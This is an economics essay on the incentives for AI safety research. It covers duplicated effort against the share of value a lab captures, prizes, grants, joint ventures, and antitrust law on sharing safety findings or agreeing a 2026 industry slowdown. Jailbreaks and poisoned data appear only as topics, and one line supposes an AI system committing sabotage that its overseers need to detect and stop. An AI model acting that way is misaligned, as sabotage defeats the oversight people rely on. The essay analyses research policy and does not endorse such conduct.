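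For a single problem, the main comparison is between duplication and capture. Denicolò and Zanchettin (2014) argue in *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?* that creative destruction matters less than economists have often assumed. In standard models where each product improves on the last, the old seller's lost profits go to customers as lower prices, so those losses cannot by themselves make research spending too high without another cause, such as duplication.

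### The captured-share test

In the basic race model, the winner received the full social value of the result, *V*. If the winner instead keeps only the captured share, *s*, each lab expects to receive

*sVh* / (*Nh* + *d*).

The last lab to join still adds the same amount to social value as before,

*Vhd* / ((*Nh* + *d*)((*N* − 1)*h* + *d*)).

Dividing the first expression by the second shows that the lab expects more than it adds when

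*s* > *d* / ((*N* − 1)*h* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the counterfactual share. A problem therefore attracts too much effort when the winner's share of the result's value exceeds the probability that its rivals would have failed to find the result in time, and too little when the winner's share is smaller than that probability.

The same threshold is easier to use when written in terms of two periods. If rivals would take *w* years on average to find the result, and it stays useful for *D* years on average, the threshold is *w* / (*w* + *D*). For example, if *w* is one year and *D* is three years, the threshold is 0.25.

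Shapiro (2008) made the underlying argument about patents in *Patent Reform*. Giving an inventor the full value of an invention can be right when nobody else could have made it. But if two firms make the same invention at the same moment, any reward exceeds what either firm added. Shapiro concluded that inventors should receive an especially small share of the value of nearly obvious inventions.

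A related version of the test uses the elasticity of invention, the percentage by which the chance of success rises when research spending rises by 1%. Denicolò and Zanchettin (2022), in *Patent Protection for Complex Technologies*, note that in simple models the best reward is proportional to this elasticity. In a race with random discovery dates, the elasticity is *d* / (*Nh* + *d*). With many labs, this is almost the same as the threshold.

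This allows a rough version of the test for ordinary inventions. Denicolò's *Do patents over-compensate innovators?* (2007) cites estimates of 0.5 or more for the elasticity and concludes that patents do not seem to pay inventors too much. Lucking and colleagues' estimated returns imply a captured share of about 0.24, well below 0.5. But λ measures nearly the same thing as the elasticity, and if it is only 0.2, as Sequeira and Neves found, a captured share of 0.24 is slightly too high.

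### Three safety problems

Suppose three safety results are each worth $100 million to society and stay useful for two years on average, so *d* = 0.5. All the inputs in this table are assumptions, not estimates.

| | Jailbreak defence | Interpretability method | Oversight of systems smarter than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labs (*N*) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Arrival rate (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
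| Average wait for a rival | 6 months | 1 year | 20 years |
| Captured share (*s*) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Last lab expects | $5.0 million | $1.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Last lab adds | $3.3 million | $4.8 million | $7.6 million |
| Verdict | Too much | Too little | Far too little |

The jailbreak defence has the highest captured share because it is the closest to product safety research, but much of the benefit still goes to people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people who suffer when someone uses AI to make intimate images of them without their consent.

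If a team costs $4 million and its lab cares only about profit, the lab will join the jailbreak race and stay out of the other two. All three decisions will be wrong, because the incentive is 1.5 times too strong for the jailbreak defence, less than a third as strong as it should be for the interpretability method, and about 45 times too weak for oversight.

The value of the result cancels out of the test, which helps because nobody knows what most safety results are worth. A funder deciding whether to pay for another team still needs an estimate of that value. If the oversight result were worth only $50 million, the second lab would add $3.8 million, less than the team's cost. The lab's incentive would still be too weak, but the second lab's project would not be worth doing.

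The test also assumes that labs keep joining until the last one barely covers its costs. If a shortage of trained researchers or some other barrier keeps labs out, a problem can have too few teams even though the incentive to join is too strong.

### What would change the verdicts

A shorter deadline strengthens the case for extra labs. If the jailbreak defence will stay useful for less than 14 months on average, the threshold rises above 0.30 and the incentive becomes too weak. A longer deadline weakens the case, but the interpretability method would have to stay useful for more than nine years, and the oversight method for almost a thousand, before the incentive became too strong.

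If AI made interpretability research five times faster, the average wait for a rival would fall from a year to about ten weeks. The threshold would drop to 0.09, just below the captured share of 0.10, and the test's result would change from too little research to too much. But if AI also brought the deadline five times closer, the threshold would return to 0.33, because it depends only on the ratio of the wait to the time left before the deadline.

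Correlation between approaches can also reverse the test's result. Suppose the five interpretability teams all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has an arrival rate of 2.5, and if it is false, they all fail. The average rate is still 0.25. But if one team succeeds, the assumption must be true, so its rivals would have succeeded about five weeks later. The threshold is then 0.05, and the incentive is too strong.

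If the assumption instead has a 50% chance of being true, and each team's arrival rate is 0.5 when it is true, the threshold is 0.20 and the original conclusion doesn't change. But if a fifth team used a different method, with an arrival rate of 0.25 whether or not the assumption was true, its threshold would be about 0.83. The same problem can therefore have too many teams using the popular approach and too few using others.

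Secrecy affects the test partly by hiding competitors. An outsider who knew of only two of the five labs working on the jailbreak defence would calculate a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.20 and wrongly conclude that the problem needed more teams.

Second, a secret result does not help everyone. Suppose each of the five labs serves a fifth of the public and never shares its defence. The fifth lab adds $10 million in expected value, because its customers cannot benefit from anyone else's work. If it still expects to earn $5 million, its incentive is now too weak. But the five labs together produce only $50 million, compared with $83 million if the first to succeed publishes.

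Extra teams are therefore a poor substitute for publication. In *Secrecy versus patenting*, Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007) studied inventions that several firms could make independently. They found that the best patent often protects an inventor less than secrecy would, and took this as a sign that patents serve mainly to spread information rather than to reward inventors.

Fishing out slows rivals. If the easy jailbreak defences run out and each lab's arrival rate halves to 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.33 and the test's result changes to too little research. The fifth lab then adds $4.8 million instead of $3.3 million, because the other four are less likely to make its work redundant. But if the rate falls to 0.01, the fifth lab adds only $1.7 million, because it will probably find nothing before the deadline.

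### Which inputs can be measured

Only the rivals' combined arrival rate matters, so there is no need to estimate the number of labs and the speed of each one separately. The time between independent discoveries roughly indicates that rate. Public papers and job advertisements can help show who is working on a problem, but they miss secret projects.

The deadline is mostly a guess, because it depends on when somebody will release a model that makes the result necessary, and forecasters' estimates of that date differ by years.

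The captured share is also uncertain, even for ordinary inventions with decades of data. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture 7% of the value at first, and that this falls to 2.2% after allowing for the way their profits shrink over time, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* For research that prevents disasters, a lab's share depends partly on what a court would make it pay for a disaster that has never happened.

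These uncertainties matter less when the threshold and the captured share are far apart. For oversight, if a rival would need two years instead of 20, and the deadline were ten years away instead of two, the threshold would be 0.17, still about eight times the captured share. The jailbreak verdict changes much more easily, since it would reverse if rivals needed more than ten months instead of six. The test is therefore better at identifying badly neglected problems than at deciding whether a busy field has one team too many.

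### Where the test fails

Some results do harm as well as good. Suppose the interpretability method brings $100 million in safety benefits but also speeds up dangerous AI development, which does $95 million in harm. Its social value is then $5 million, so a lab that still earns $10 million from it has a captured share of 2, which is above any possible threshold. If the harm is greater than $100 million, the formula no longer applies, because the best number of labs is zero.

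The test also assumes that only the winner gains. If the losers can also use the result, *s* should be reduced by the share that a lab would get from a rival's success, multiplied by the chance that a rival would succeed in time without the lab's help. If each loser gets a share of 0.15 in the jailbreak example, *s* falls to 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so the verdict changes from too much research to too little.

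Researchers at a university or government institute may earn the same salary whoever gets a result first, so a captured share does not describe their incentives. Those who compete for credit gain from being first, but the credit may depend little on how useful the result is. A clever attack on a chatbot could win more attention than a dull method that prevents more accidents.

Some results are useful only in combination. A method for detecting sabotage by an AI system may be worthless without a safe way to stop the system, and vice versa. Denicolò and Zanchettin found that such inventions deserve a larger total reward, because their elasticities are added together. If each of the two methods had an elasticity of 0.2, the two winners together should keep about 40% of the joint value. A funder who counted only what each method was worth alone would conclude that neither deserved any money.

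## Joint research, prizes, public funding and antitrust law

A remedy that increases research on a neglected problem can increase waste on one that many labs already study. Its effect depends largely on whether it changes the value of a result to a lab, who funds the work, or how much the labs decide jointly.

### When rivals set their research budgets together

In "Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers" (1988), Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin asked whether two rivals do more research when they choose their budgets jointly. In their model, a firm's research lowers its own production cost and lowers its rival's by a fraction θ of that amount. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers.

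Suppose buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Each firm then sells one-third of

100 − 2 × (its own cost) + (its rival's cost).

If one firm's research cuts its own cost by $1, its rival's cost falls by θ dollars. The rival sells 2θ/3 more units because its own cost fell and 1/3 fewer because its competitor's cost fell, so it gains on balance only when θ is above 0.5. A firm that chooses its research spending alone ignores this effect on its rival, but partners take it into account. Cooperation therefore raises research spending when spillovers are above the threshold and lowers it when they are below. Under these assumptions, the threshold is 0.5 for any number of firms.

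The table assumes production costs $60 a unit before any research, and a firm pays 2*x*² to cut that cost by *x* dollars. "Secret" means θ = 0 and "shared" means θ = 1.

| Results | Budgets | Cut from own research | Total cut per firm | Research bill per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Separate | $5.00 | $5.00 | $50 | $70.00 |
| Secret | Joint | $2.35 | $2.35 | $11 | $71.76 |
| Shared | Separate | $2.50 | $5.00 | $12.50 | $70.00 |
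| Shared | Joint | $5.71 | $11.43 | $65 | $65.71 |

Sharing results gives the same progress for a quarter of the money. Agreeing on budgets without sharing results cuts progress by more than half and raises the price. Doing both gives the most progress and the lowest price. But if the partners also stop competing for customers, the price rises to $73.33, even though they do more research than in any row of the table.

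Safety research resembles the high-spillover case when any lab can use it or when it prevents accidents that would hurt the whole industry. Joint budgets should increase this kind of research, but they could reduce work on secret methods that win customers from rivals.

A joint venture still counts only its members' gains, so it would fund the exploratory project described earlier but not the one that lowered the risk of a disaster.

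### How a joint venture changes the choice of project

Rivals tend to duplicate the cheaper projects. Suppose two labs want a solution that is worth 100 to its finder, and they split the reward if both succeed. Each lab can try a cheap approach that costs 5 or an expensive one that costs 20. Each approach has an independent 50% chance of working, and two labs that try the same approach succeed or fail together.

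Both labs choose the cheap approach, for an expected gain of 25 − 5 = 20 each, because a lab that switched to the expensive one would expect to gain only 37.5 − 20 = 17.5. A joint venture would try each approach once, for a total cost of 25 instead of 10. This would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75% and the labs' combined expected gain from 40 to 50.

A joint venture can also drop an approach that competing labs would have tried. If the two approaches cost 15 and 26, competing labs try both, because a lab expects a profit of 11.5 from the expensive approach and only 10 from joining its rival on the cheap one. A joint venture would try only the cheap approach, because adding the expensive one would raise its expected reward by 25 but cost 26. If the solution is worth 200 to society, however, the expensive approach would have added an expected social benefit of 50, which is more than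 its cost.

So the case for merging two safety teams is strongest when they are doing the same work. If they are trying different methods, a merger may remove the variety that made the second team useful.

### Patents, prizes and contracts

In "The Economics of Invention Incentives: Patents, Prizes, and Research Contracts" (1983), Brian Wright compared three ways to pay for research. A patent ties the reward to what buyers will pay, so the government does not have to estimate the invention's value, but patents restrict use. A prize leaves everyone free to use the result, but someone has to choose the amount. Any team can compete for a patent or a prize, so both can attract too many teams. With a research contract, the funder decides how many teams to pay, but may know less than researchers do about what is worth trying. Wright concluded that any of the three can be best, depending on who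 knows what and how serious duplication is.

The right size for a prize can be well below the social value of the research. The interpretability method from the previous section was worth $100 million to society, of which the winner kept $10 million. If each team costs $4 million, no profit-seeking lab will start, although five teams would be best for society. A $20 million prize brings in exactly five. A $100 million prize, equal to the method's full social value, brings in 25 teams, which together spend $100 million on a race worth $93 million. The larger prize overcorrects for the winner's small share of the value, and the duplicated spending cancels out the entire gain from the research.

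The funder could instead pay five teams $4 million each. This sets the number of teams, but if half the applicants have no chance of success and the funder cannot tell which, only two or three of the five could succeed. A prize discourages teams from entering if they know they have no chance.

Patents are poorly suited to shared-risk safety research. Customers will pay little for a lower risk of global catastrophe, so a patent on a method that reduces that risk would earn little. Any lab that didn't buy a licence would also keep taking the risk.

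Prizes need an agreed test of success, which many safety problems lack. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, held a contest for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, as nobody had solved the problem. A contest like this brings in new people cheaply, but the winners depend on the judges' opinions, so entrants have a reason to write what the judges already like.

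### When grants add research and when they replace it

Grants do the most good where the captured share is low, because a lab would not otherwise have paid for the work. In the earlier example of oversight for systems smarter than people, a second team costs $4 million and adds $7.6 million in social value, but its lab expects to earn only $0.2 million, so the team would not exist without a grant.

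In the jailbreak defence race, by contrast, six labs would enter with their own money at $4 million a team. If a funder pays for a seventh team, each of the other six expects to earn $3.75 million instead of $4.3 million, so one of them leaves. The funder has then spent $4 million without increasing the number of teams.

Public research funding can replace private spending, which economists call crowding out. About a third of the studies reviewed in "Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?" (2000), by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, reported this effect. Sabrina Howell's "Financing Innovation" (2017) found more encouraging results for small firms by comparing applicants that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with applicants that narrowly missed out. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, and the effects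 were larger for firms that were short of money. By analogy, a grant to a new safety nonprofit probably adds more research than one to a frontier lab.

Grants can also raise salaries instead of output. If a field has 100 researchers on $200,000 each and nobody else can do the work, an extra $4 million a year may just raise their pay to $240,000. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that ignoring this effect could make government research spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it is. In a field short of trained people, funding training may therefore increase output more than funding projects.

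### What the labs and governments already fund

The leading American labs cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that they launched in July 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
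- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update does not count what they shared or measure whether it prevented any harm. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. It also planned to develop tools too sensitive to release publicly, so outside researchers may still repeat work that every member has seen.

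None of the three categories includes a lab's plans for unfinished research. The agreement can spread a warning quickly after a discovery, but it does not obviously stop two members from duplicating six months of work on the same defence.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to a figure cited by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group. The fund started with about 3.5 cents for every $1,000 of that. The fund lets labs split the cost of work that none would fund alone, but it is too small to do much about the gap between private and social value.

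The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had also chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. By funding that many projects, it can support approaches that competition neglects. Its success will depend on whether the reviewers choose projects that differ from one another and how many the labs would have done anyway.

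### What competitors may lawfully share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of a lawsuit can stop labs from cooperating even when a court would probably have approved. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may be the reason, although labs also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals.

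A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damage, which can be enough to keep a lab out of joint research. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $5 million to a lab and carries a 1% chance that a court will find it did $200 million of harm. With triple damages, the lab's expected cost is $6 million, so it stays out. With single damages, the expected cost is $2 million, so it takes part.

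The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits the antitrust liability of qualifying research ventures to single damages and requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason, but it does not protect agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Felstead proposes a similar exemption for AI risks, or at least new guidance. Miller, by contrast, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to coordinate under existing law than the debate suggests.

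In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones. In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour, a description of conduct that the agencies would not challenge, covering AI safety and AI security. It quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who considers joint research the strongest case for safe harbours because it reduces duplicated costs and can benefit society far more than it benefits any participant. Experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November.

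There is a good case for an antitrust safe harbour for sharing test results, warnings and finished methods. In the model of two rivals, sharing alone cut research costs by three-quarters and left prices unchanged. Sharing also weakened each firm's incentive to do research, which is a reason to combine it with public funding but hardly a reason to prohibit it.

### Why agreeing to slow down is a different question

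An agreed slowdown is meant to reduce what competitors produce. It addresses the race to build advanced AI and may not reduce duplicated safety research. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to break antitrust law.

Felstead argues that a pause would look like a cartel because, to make it work, labs would need to commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a closely monitored pause that begins only when a model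 fails a safety test. If a law required labs to stop at that point, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because labs would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wanted the government to permit some of the conversations between companies that a slowdown would require. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Lehane compared this work to airlines helping one another with safety. The comparison fits sharing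 safety findings much better than it fits an agreement to slow AI development.

On 18 September four paying subscribers sued the four companies in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

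The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by its own choice, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, and they do not say that the safety fears are fake. A win for them would therefore not make it illegal to share a jailbreak or a method for catching deception, but it could make company lawyers more cautious about sharing either, especially since the complaint cites Lehane's remarks about safety work.

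### The proposed exemption and its critics

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption in an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the *Congressional Record* (2026) for 13 July. It would let companies exchange information or assistance on serious AI risks in good faith without notifying anyone. They could also coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI, but only after telling the Attorney General in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go.

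A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. Under the amendment, the sharing clause does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market, but the clause about delays has no such limit. The exemption covers risks including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. It would probably not cover research on chatbots that make lonely people dependent on them. The exemption would thus help most with research on shared risks, where labs capture the least of the benefit.

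It is unclear what became of the amendment. A source told Bloomberg in mid-September that it was part of the defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) places the senators' success earlier in the year.

The administration has been hostile to the companies' requests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports the same charge. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a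 ruse, though they want a properly structured way to hold safety talks.

Economic theory gives the critics some support. In the model of two rivals, firms that keep their results secret but agree on smaller research budgets earn more, while customers pay higher prices. Labs could therefore profit from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, so their willingness to sign an agreement is weak evidence that a slowdown is needed. The same profits would make a necessary slowdown easier to sustain. Outsiders can judge the agreement better by its terms than by the labs' willingness to sign it, for example by checking whether an independent body decides when the slowdown begins and ends.

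The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects short answers from antitrust experts selected by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies, possibly through review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

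A review letter could also help labs divide research topics among themselves, an arrangement that lies between sharing and slowing. This would directly reduce duplication, but a promise to stay out of a rival's topic could look like dividing up a market. Labs could get part of the benefit with less legal risk if each published what it was working on and then chose its topics independently, much as structural biologists once announced that they had grown a crystal.
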